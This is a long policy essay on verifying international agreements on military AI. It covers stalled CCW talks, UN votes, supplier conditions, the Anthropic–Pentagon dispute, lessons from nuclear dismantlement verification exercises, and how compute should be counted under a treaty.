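*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a new draft offered a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia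 reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

According to Jurist, delegates approved a draft final document that gives the work to a group of government experts, who will meet in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after those meetings whether the result is binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours binding rules, argues that states will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

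The Swiss view has some merit, because experts who draft an instrument can at least work out what human control would require. But the United States and Russia can block the text during drafting and again when states decide on its legal force. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could make it politically harder to use them, but its members would have no legal claim against a government that stayed out.

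### Summit declarations and UN votes

Support from the leading military powers has also weakened in less formal forums. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in 2023, when about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number endorsed a fuller document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. None of these documents is binding, so fear of legal obligations cannot fully explain the decline.

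Votes in the UN General Assembly show a similar change in the American position. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. That month the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. A year later a new resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

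States were more divided over AI in nuclear command. A General Assembly resolution on its risks passed in late 2025 with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, and neither the United States nor Russia supported it. Such resolutions don't bind states. They show how many governments would object to a practice, which may make it more embarrassing, but the governments whose systems matter most can vote no and continue the practice.

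### Tools that depend on openness

Several cooperative tools could make states' promises more credible. In the deterrence condition, they raise either p, the chance of detection, or L, the loss a state expects if it gets caught. The tools differ a good deal in who can impose that loss.

The oldest mechanism is the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. China and Russia belong to the protocol. The United States does not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. No state has to publish its reviews, and a single review is of little use for software that changes every month. States could share their methods, such as the tests a targeting program must pass and the changes that require a new review, without revealing the results for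 any particular weapon. If a reviewer finds a weapon unlawful, the reviewer's own armed forces bear the consequences. A foreign government can impose consequences only if it was going to buy the weapon or fight alongside the forces using it.

Incident notification works differently, because the state that sends the message admits a failure and may reveal a weakness. In 1986 the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster two days late, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months governments had agreed on a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents likely to affect their neighbours, though it lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A failure of military software releases nothing that a neighbour could measure, so a government could usually conceal it. States will therefore mostly use the channel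 to share news that they want the other side to have.

If an uncrewed vessel turns towards a foreign warship because of a fault, the vessel's owner wants to warn the warship's captain at once. The captain has to consider that an attacker might send the same message, but the warning can still be valuable. It is easier to believe if the owner also does something visible, such as cutting the vessel's engines.

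Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Brookings recommends similar US-China exchanges, in which each side would explain how it identifies and reduces a specific risk and contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. Such exchanges could spread good practice, but neither government could use them to penalise the other.

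After a serious incident, states can investigate together. When a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint team. Russia did not cooperate and in 2015 vetoed a proposed UN tribunal. The team still traced the launcher to a Russian brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence, none of whom has gone to prison for it. Investigators identified the missile from wreckage, photographs and intercepted calls. To find out whether a person or a program had chosen the target, they would need sealed attack records from the weapon's owner, which an uncooperative owner would refuse to open.

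Peer review examines a state's general practice rather than a single event. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, sends assessors from its member countries to examine one another's laws and how well those laws work. It publishes the results and lists the countries with serious failings, and banks elsewhere then deal more cautiously with customers in those countries. Reviewers of military AI could examine how a state trains operators and whether commanders accept refusals. But no bank or market would react to a bad report. Only partners that depend on the state's forces, or that it depends on, could penalize it.

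### Conditions on weapons and chips

A state can penalise violations more easily when it supplies the weapons. A country that exports armed drones could require the buyer to keep a person in charge of each attack, and could stop sending spare parts and software updates if the buyer broke this condition. Suppliers have taken similar steps for other reasons. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme after Turkey took delivery of Russian air-defence missiles.

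In the earlier case of G = 10 and L = 1, the prospect of losing a supplier might raise L to 10, which would cut the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 91% to 50%. But L includes only what the supplier could still take away, and a buyer who can get similar drones elsewhere loses much less. The condition also constrains only the buyer, since Turkey had no comparable leverage over the United States.

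The US limit on chip sales to China and the new restrictions on data centres abroad exist to keep an American lead, so they do not give Washington the same power over Beijing. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which AsiaOne describes as Nvidia's second-tier chip. He did not present either restriction as a penalty for breaking a promise about human control. If the restrictions stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to keep such a promise.

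To turn the controls into an incentive, Washington would have to offer to relax them in exchange for evidence of restraint, and threaten to restore them. China might not value the offer much, since Bessent also said that it had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. Any chips the United States did supply might strengthen the forces whose conduct it doubted.

Allies could also certify one another's systems before fighting together. They could agree on a common test for software that recommends targets and refuse to connect any system that fails it to their shared networks. The state that controls the network or the bases can enforce exclusion, which harms the state left out. In practice, the largest member of an alliance can exclude a small one far more easily than the reverse. The cluster munitions treaty shows how states may accommodate a powerful ally. It lets its members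 join operations with countries that still use the weapons, but members may not use them themselves or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. An alliance could adopt a similar rule for AI, but smaller members might then help with attacks that their own rules forbid.

### When the supplier is a company

Companies also supply military AI, and one has tried to limit how its own government uses it. Anthropic, whose Claude model was used in the Maven targeting system, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

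Courts have divided over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

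So far the customer has penalized the supplier, the opposite of what supplier conditions are supposed to achieve. The appeals court's reasoning also matters beyond this case. A company can enforce a condition only if it can see how the customer uses the model, or can change or withdraw the model. If the armed forces regard that ability as a threat, they will prefer models that the supplier cannot access after delivery, and the supplier then has no means of enforcing its promise.

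A government can also easily get around one company's refusal if others are willing to sell. A version of xAI's Grok has been used in Maven too. All the leading suppliers would have to insist on the same condition, and a government could still train its own model or use an open-weight one.

Even a successful contract would give a rival state little assurance. China could not see its terms, could not sue if the Pentagon broke them, and would have no say if the two parties changed them. There is also little reason to expect a Chinese company to be better able to refuse its own armed forces.

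### Criminal law at home

A state can threaten its own commanders and officials with prison. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to criminalize the acts it bans for anyone under their jurisdiction. An AI agreement could require the same for launching an attack without the required approval, falsifying the record of an attack, or switching a weapon into a forbidden mode.

Such a law would apply to people whom foreign governments cannot reach. It might also protect an officer who refused an order to remove a safeguard, because the officer could cite the law. But the government that might want to cheat would also control the prosecutors, and it could classify the evidence or decline to bring a case. Other states could only ask for a prosecution, or arrest a suspect who travelled abroad. The International Criminal Court can try war crimes if national courts will not,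 but the United States, Russia and China are not members, and an attack without human approval is not in itself a crime the court covers.

Guilt would also be hard to prove. If an operator approved 300 targets in a shift and one was a school, a prosecutor would have to show what the operator knew about that target. A clear duty, such as the proposed requirement to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, is easier to enforce than a general demand for judgement.

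### Building confidence or giving false comfort

Lonergan argues that the US-China measures make more sense as confidence-building measures than as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that a misunderstanding is less likely to start a war. The lack of inspectors is not a failure by this standard. The dialogue and the channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and Lonergan does not expect them to.

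Some evidence suggests that the United States and China have a shared interest to build on. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts as risks of military AI. But the two governments may be concerned about different incidents, since China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. Washington might want to hear about a fault in a warning system, while Beijing might be at least as concerned about an American model that spread political material in China.

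Cold War experience supports Lonergan's case up to a point. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. The agreement had no inspectors, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Both crews were present at each encounter, which helped because each could see whether the other had kept the rules. An incident channel for drones and uncrewed ships could work similarly. But this approach could not work for a promise to keep a person in charge of a nuclear decision, because the other side never sees the decision being made.

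An unverified promise can also do harm if a government relaxes because of it. How much the promise should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a state that intends to cheat is to make it too. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will keep humans in control. If a sincere government would sign a pledge 90% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time, a signature should raise the analyst's estimate only to 53%. If signing exposed a cheat to real consequences, and only 30% of insincere governments would sign, the estimate should rise to 75%. The present pledges look much more like the first case.

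The two governments do not seem much reassured so far. When Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the November understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he promised tight controls on chips. The greater danger may be that legislators and the public stop asking for evidence once they hear that the two presidents have agreed to keep humans in charge. Lonergan's reading guards against this, because a government that calls the measures confidence-building admits that it still cannot check whether the other side is complying.

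## How states without advanced AI can take part

When the United States and China promise each other to keep people in charge, other governments have even fewer ways than those two to check that the promise is kept. Most don't train leading models or own large AI data centres, and few have satellites or spies that could watch the states that do. But they may face AI weapons in their own wars. A verifier would also need help from some of them, because they make chips and equipment or host data centres for foreign companies.

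### Four positions

What a state could usefully declare depends on what it has.

| Position | What it could declare | What it would want assured |
|---|---|---|
| Trains leading models, such as the United States and China | Large data centres, chips, training runs, and any military uses that the treaty limits | That its rival complies and that inspectors don't carry off its secrets |
| Hosts data centres or makes chips and equipment, such as Malaysia, the Netherlands and South Korea | Sites, owners and large tenants; chips or machines sold, and to whom | That competing suppliers follow the same rules and that foreign tenants don't draw it into a violation |
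| Uses only imported or open-weight systems | Military AI systems, their suppliers and any further training | That suppliers can't spy through the systems or switch them off |
| Has almost no AI | That it has no large group of chips; any large imports | That others won't use forbidden weapons against it, and that it can get civilian AI later |

Some countries fit more than one row, and one data centre can involve several states. Suppose an American company owns a site in Malaysia and rents 5,000 chips there to a developer from another country. Malaysia can let inspectors into the building and the owner can name the developer, but only the developer knows what it ran on the chips. A treaty would need declarations from all three, which inspectors could compare.

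Governments have accepted similar duties before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. The IAEA also offers states with very little nuclear material a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most routine inspections. Under an AI version, a state with almost no AI could be asked to declare that it has no group of chips above an agreed size, and to report when that changes. This would be a small burden on the state, and the verifier would have a declaration to check if someone tried to hide a data centre there.

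### Checking a bomb without learning to build one

Norway and the United Kingdom have studied how a state can inspect a technology that it lacks and must not copy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other states build nuclear weapons, and forbids its other members to seek such help. A Norwegian inspector checking that Britain has dismantled a warhead must therefore not learn how the warhead works.

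Norway and the United Kingdom started working on how to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons in 2007 and swapped roles for their first exercises, according to their report *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). The exercises took place at a mock weapons complex in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009. Norwegians played the hosts from "Torland", which had ten bombs left and had offered to dismantle one under inspection. British experts played the inspectors from "Luvania", which had no bombs. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, so nobody handled anything secret.

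They jointly designed an information barrier, and each country built one. The design works as follows:

1. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any of the device's modules, and then take the removed ones apart to look for tampering.
2. The host's staff place a detector next to a sealed container while the inspectors watch.
3. The device compares the gamma rays from the container with those of the declared material.
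4. It shows a green light if they match and a red one if they don't, then deletes the measurements.

The inspectors used the barrier four times in June 2009, and the light was green each time. They did not practise authenticating the equipment the host supplied. They sealed containers and rooms, marked the seals with glitter in glue, and compared photographs to check that nobody had replaced a seal. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, but the inspectors still concluded with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process.

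They could not show that it had originally been a bomb. The two governments call this the initialization problem, and in 2010 they could not say how a state without nuclear weapons might help solve it.

A later exercise went worse for the inspectors. In December 2010 Norwegians inspected a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the hosts had instructions to put security first and to wait for requests. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the hosts withheld building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The Norwegians could not work out how someone might smuggle material out and left with an incomplete understanding. These were friendly governments that wanted the exercise to succeed, so inspecting a rival's military data centre would probably be harder.

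The partners improved the barrier. In 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. It now checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. They still describe it as a research tool.

Much of this carries over to AI. A state without advanced AI could help design a trusted cluster, choose servers at random to take apart, and watch the operator erase the data. Its experts can confirm that two hashes match without knowing how to train a leading model. They can also practise on something more realistic than cobalt, since open-weight models work much like secret ones. They would face a version of the initialization problem when confirming that the model under test was the one in use.

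The parallel with warheads fails because models can be copied. Inspectors can keep track of a warhead by following it from room to room, but sealing one copy of a model does not show whether others exist. Leaks would also do more damage. Baker notes that getting the nuclear material is the hardest step in making a bomb, so a stolen design is of limited use on its own. Stolen weights, however, will run on chips that many countries already have, and an inspector could memorise a training method that halves the compute needed.

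Norway was also an unusual partner because it had no nuclear weapons but sent experts from four laboratories, including specialists in radiation and seismology. Few states without advanced AI have comparable expertise in chips, cryptography and model testing.

### Thirty countries and an unsealed container

A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, has tried to spread such expertise since it began in December 2014. By 2024 its members were the European Union and 30 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, according to Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). The members divided the dismantling of a warhead into 14 steps, then held exercises to test ways of checking those steps. After ten years they judged that they had a "substantial toolkit".

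An exercise in April 2022 showed how easily inspectors can lose track of an object. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022) reports that 24 experts from the United States, France and nine states without nuclear weapons took part at the German research centre. They played inspectors, hosts and evaluators in the dismantling of a fictional country's warhead. The inspectors had cameras, radiation detectors and electronic seals, and used hashes to confirm that nobody had altered their photographs.

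The University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes what went wrong on the fourth day. The inspectors should have sealed the container of nuclear material in the room where the hosts had dismantled the warhead. The hosts mistakenly suggested another room, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had checked that room for hidden compartments or radioactive sources. One inspector watched the sealing, one of the two cameras failed for a few minutes, and the hosts brought in a replacement terminal that nobody had authenticated.

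The hosts were confident that no material had gone missing, but the inspectors refused to confirm the dismantlement. They would not rely on their own colleagues' word, because an inspector might have been inattentive or taken a bribe.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes these exercises favorably. The praise is fair with regard to expertise, since the teams made mistakes when nothing was at stake. But the evaluators found that many participants did not know the procedures well enough, and several participants called themselves novices in verification. Inspectors from states without advanced AI would probably need years of such practice, and the refusal to certify is a good habit for them to learn early.

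A similar exercise for AI could use a small site. The hosts could declare a week's work on a few hundred chips and try to hide a training run among the permitted jobs. Inspectors from a dozen countries would then check the hardware, choose records to re-run and decide whether to believe the declaration.

Two of the partnership's weaknesses would probably carry over to an AI partnership. At Jülich, specialists from American, Japanese and German institutions brought and operated some of the main instruments, and they formally belonged to the host team. The best chips and testing software for an AI inspection would likewise come from the countries under inspection. The second weakness is that China and Russia are missing from the partnership. They attended only in its first phase, according to Hiroshima for Peace. An AI partnership without China could train many inspectors, but it could not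 show that China would accept their methods.

### Data for every member

Sharing data is another way to include states that lack the technology. The network that detects nuclear tests, run by the CTBTO, will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 were operating by November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. They pick up ground shaking, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. The comprehensive test ban is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but its 187 signatories assigned a preparatory commission to operate the network provisionally (CTBTO, 2025).

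The head of the organisation says, in a statement published by Kazakhstan's national data centre (KNDC), that the network detected all six declared nuclear tests of this century. This is good evidence, but six tests is a small sample. A network that caught only 61% of such tests would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all six, and a count of declared tests cannot include secret ones. Confidence in the network therefore also depends on the physics of explosions and on tests of the instruments.

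All signatories of the nuclear test-ban treaty can get its monitoring data, but a small state gains little if nobody there can interpret them. CTBTO (2026) describes the National Data Centres for All programme, which aims to give every signatory the means to analyse the data, with training that is often in its own language. A government with its own analysts doesn't have to rely on the United States or Russia to interpret a suspicious tremor.

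An AI agreement could give all its members satellite images of data centres, totals from the chip register and reports of alarms. If the United States accused China of running an undeclared site, Kenya or Chile could examine the images themselves. States could start sharing this data before a treaty came into force, as they did with the nuclear test ban.

A nuclear explosion sends waves into other countries whether or not the tester consents, but a data centre sends out very little that reveals what it is computing. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from inside the inspected state. It would also be more sensitive than a record of a tremor, which doesn't help anyone build a bomb, because a fast recording of a chip's power use might reveal the design of a model. Members could safely receive the images and the totals, but probably only the alarms from the power meters.

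### What these states bring and what they lack

Inspectors from a country with no leading AI company have less to gain from stealing a model, though someone could still bribe them or their government. Their presence also makes a finding harder to dismiss as an American or Chinese accusation. Participants in the Norwegian exercises thought states without nuclear weapons would be vital to wide acceptance of any system for verifying dismantlement.

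A neutral country could also host the trusted cluster. Harack and colleagues consider placing a jointly verified data centre on neutral ground. This would ease the fear that the building's owner had rigged it, but each side would have to send sensitive records abroad and trust the host to resist pressure. A host that depends on American chips or Chinese loans might not seem neutral for long. A country could start with something easier, such as hosting an exercise. Namibia agreed to host one for the test-ban organisation in 2026.

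States that supply the chip industry have the strongest leverage. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling or servicing the machines that make advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory. But these countries depend on their customers, and on the United States for defence, so they might act readily against China but hardly at all against the United States. China would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state. The IAEA already inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under special arrangements, and AI inspectors would need similar ones for TSMC.

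Smaller states also have many votes, which can make an agreement more legitimate even if they cannot bind the largest military powers.

Most of these states lack the ability to judge evidence independently. In the joint tests of AI agents, Kenya wrote and translated tasks while others ran the models. Access to intelligence is even more unequal. Baker explains that IAEA inspectors rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies when they look for secret nuclear sites. An AI verifier would probably get most of its tips from the United States, which could pass on evidence against its rivals and withhold evidence about its allies.

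Commercial satellite images reduce this dependence, since any government can buy the kind analysts used to study Huawei's site at Horinger. But to learn what a site's chips are computing, states without advanced AI need a treaty right of access and someone who can tell whether the hosts have shown them enough.

### Having AI without building it

Any list of "states with AI" would soon be out of date, because a country can get a strong model by downloading one. AI also has no distinct event, comparable to a nuclear test, that could show which states have it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on such an event, recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

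Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long a country that relies on open-weight models has to wait to match closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on an index of AI progress. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

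The gap changes with each release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap then grew by a day every day. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing model could be longer. Neither index measures how useful a model would be to an army.

Running such a model takes little equipment. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, it needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips would hold the weights, and two servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for the computation. These 16 chips would be just few enough to escape monitoring under the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence.

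Two servers might be enough for a headquarters that wants to summarise intelligence reports or plan attacks, though they can't serve a whole country. A state could therefore go from almost no AI to a capable military system in a few weeks, without training anything or building a data centre. A state's declarations should depend on what it has and does, such as how many chips it has or which weapons it connects to a model, and it should have to update them when these change.

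Open weights also undermine limits on the leading states. Suppose Washington and Beijing spend a year negotiating a ban on using models above some level of ability. If open-weight models stay three or four months behind the leading ones, anyone will be able to download models of that level well before the ban is signed. The two governments could forbid developers to release the weights of such models, but they could not recall copies already in circulation. A ban on release would also do the most harm to countries that rely on open weights to avoid being cut off by a foreign supplier, and those countries would want something in return.

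### Unequal duties

A common objection is that an agreement between unequal states won't last, or won't be reached at all. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that arms control treaties succeeded because they regulated power between equals. START and New START set the same limits for both sides. By Mahmood's figures, China makes only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States, and American developers are six to twelve months ahead. Some in Washington want to extend that lead to two years before they negotiate.

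The argument is partly persuasive for a deal between the United States and China, because a state that is behind will resist limits that keep it there. But which state is behind depends on the measure. China is far behind in making chips, but its best open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. Mahmood also recognizes that the weaker side might agree to a disadvantage because it expects to lose the race.

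States of very unequal power can evidently agree on rules and check compliance, as they do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets five members keep their nuclear weapons, while the others promise not to acquire any and must accept IAEA inspections. Baker counts only ten states that have not made this promise in some treaty, the five nuclear-armed members and five states outside the system. Early inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities, but Baker found no known major failure of the stronger inspections that followed.

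The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not show that powerful states will give anything up. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for help with nuclear energy and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Many of these states think the nuclear powers have not kept their part of the agreement. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war against Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), so unequal duties were not the only problem. The nuclear powers also disagreed about whether and how to reduce their arsenals, and active stockpiles had grown in 2025.

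States without advanced AI would know this history and would probably ask for more than promises if offered a similar bargain. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) finds that the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates both attract members by supporting peaceful uses of the technology. For AI, this support could include chips, training or access to models. A violator could lose these benefits, which would help deter cheating.

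But the help can make a violation possible. Two countries that received 1,000 chips each could together run the forbidden 2,000-chip job from the earlier example. Harack and colleagues think states could verify chip sharing today if the sender considers the risk of misuse tolerable. They see fewer obstacles when states pool resources for a common goal. A shared data centre would fit this approach, since the chips would stay in one place and every member could see how the others used them. But it would not satisfy a government that wants systems nobody else can switch off.

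States without advanced AI could also ask the leading powers to accept inspections at least as strict as everyone else's and to set dates for any further limits. They could also refuse to sign a permanent agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons then lost the option of letting it lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm. An AI agreement that needed renewal every few years would preserve that leverage, though the leading states might hesitate to open their data centres under an agreement that could soon expire.

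## The international standards that verification needs

States with unequal means can inspect one another only if their inspectors judge evidence the same way. A standard is good enough when two inspectors who apply it to the same evidence reach the same verdict. An AI agreement would need such standards for at least six tasks: counting chips and compute, declaring them, certifying the security of monitoring devices, testing models, recording human control, and deciding which incidents to report.

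Negotiators could test a draft standard before signing anything by giving two teams the same file on a site, keeping the teams apart and comparing their verdicts. The file would need to include violations and borderline cases, because teams that each approve 90% of what they see will agree 82% of the time even if they decide at random. Agreement also doesn't show that a verdict is right, since a bad rule can lead both teams to the same mistake.

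### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have a standard that largely passes this test. It starts from the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

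The IAEA also estimates how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gave inspectors one month to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines follow the estimates only loosely, and a state that took plutonium metal could have bomb parts ready weeks before the deadline for detecting the loss.

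The same glossary sets the chance of detection at 90% where the IAEA wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. It usually limits false alarms to 5%. Inspectors use these numbers to work out how much to check. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each. A state that wanted a significant quantity would have to empty eight of them. Inspectors would need to check about 250 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, or 28 for a 20% chance. Any two inspectors would arrive at the same numbers, and both would have to treat 8 missing kilograms as a possible anomaly.

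The figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium is partly a convention. A bomb can be made with less, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms. But the figure is stable, and is the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries.

AI has no equivalent yet. The IAEA could start from a single outcome, a nuclear explosion, whereas states have not agreed on which AI capability they most want to prevent. Even if they had, the compute needed to reach it would keep falling as training methods improved. Turning a permitted model into a forbidden one can also be very quick. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example would take 60 days on 20 chips but only about 14 hours on 2,000, so a deadline based on conversion time would be shorter than a day. A state can also copy a model as often as it likes, whereas it needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for each bomb.

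States could still settle on a conventional figure, as they did for plutonium, but they would also have to agree on how to change it.

### Procedures and measurements

Most existing AI standards are process standards, which set out steps to follow. An inspector can use one to confirm that somebody followed those steps. A measurement standard sets out how to measure a quantity, such as kilograms of plutonium, which the inspector can compare with a limit.

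The best-known process standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies. *Artificial intelligence* (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, such as how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. It has also become a European standard. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so an arms manufacturer could seek a certificate. Two auditors might well agree that the manufacturer deserved one, but a verifier would then know only that the company assesses risks, not whether its drone complies with a treaty.

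Procedures for handling evidence matter. In the German warhead exercise, inspectors refused to confirm the dismantlement because their colleagues had sealed a container in a room that nobody had checked. A better radiation detector would not have solved this. An AI treaty would need similar rules for sealing servers and carrying records to a trusted cluster. It would also need numbers to compare with its limits.

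### One stock of chips, several totals

Counting chips is the need closest to having a usable measurement standard, thanks to American export law. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips partly by how many trillion operations they performed per second. Exporters objected that neither the rule nor the industry had a consistent definition of an "operation", so two engineers could get different results for the same chip. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department agency in charge accepted the objection and replaced the unit with total processing performance, or TPP. Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

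TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula doubles M because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The last term, b, is the length of the numbers in bits. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

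The length of the numbers matters because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise ones. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) defined the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed. Their organisation, Epoch AI, has since switched to 8-bit speed because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference, as its *AI Chip Sales* explains.

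A hypothetical site has 4,000 Nvidia A100s (introduced in 2020), 4,000 H100s (2022) and 2,000 B200s (2024). The table converts them into H100-equivalents by peak speed in three formats for floating-point numbers, which AI training mostly uses.

| Format counted | A100s | H100s | B200s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,280 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 10,280 |
| 8-bit | 640 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 9,640 |
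| 4-bit | 640 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 14,640 |

At 16 bits, an A100 is about 0.32 times as fast as an H100, and a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it is counted at its 16-bit speed in the second row and its share halves. Only the B200 has a 4-bit mode, which doubles its share in the third row. With a treaty limit of 10,000, the site would exceed the limit in the first row, stay within it in the second, and exceed it by almost half in the third.

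Even "8-bit speed" is not precise enough. The A100 can process 8-bit whole numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, and Epoch AI's definition accepts either kind of number. Under that definition, the second total rises to 10,280 and the site is in breach again.

TPP removes much of this problem because it multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long keeps the same score. The site would score about 163 million, or roughly 10,300 H100-equivalents, with each chip counted at its highest score. But not all chips follow this pattern. Nvidia's B300 is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so it scores about 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits. The American rule uses the higher score.

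Governments would have strong views on the choice. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the American think tank IFP, estimates how much AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026 if none were exported or smuggled to China. The United States would gain 21 times as much as China if Nvidia's Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much if they are counted at their 4-bit speed. Under a cap on compute, the United States would presumably prefer to count in 8 bits.

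A count based on processing speed also leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a model can produce answers. Such a count treats the H100 and H200 as equal because they have the same peak speed, even though the H200 has more and faster memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6 times. If both trends continued, a state that kept its 8-bit compute constant could still run about 77% more agent work after a year.

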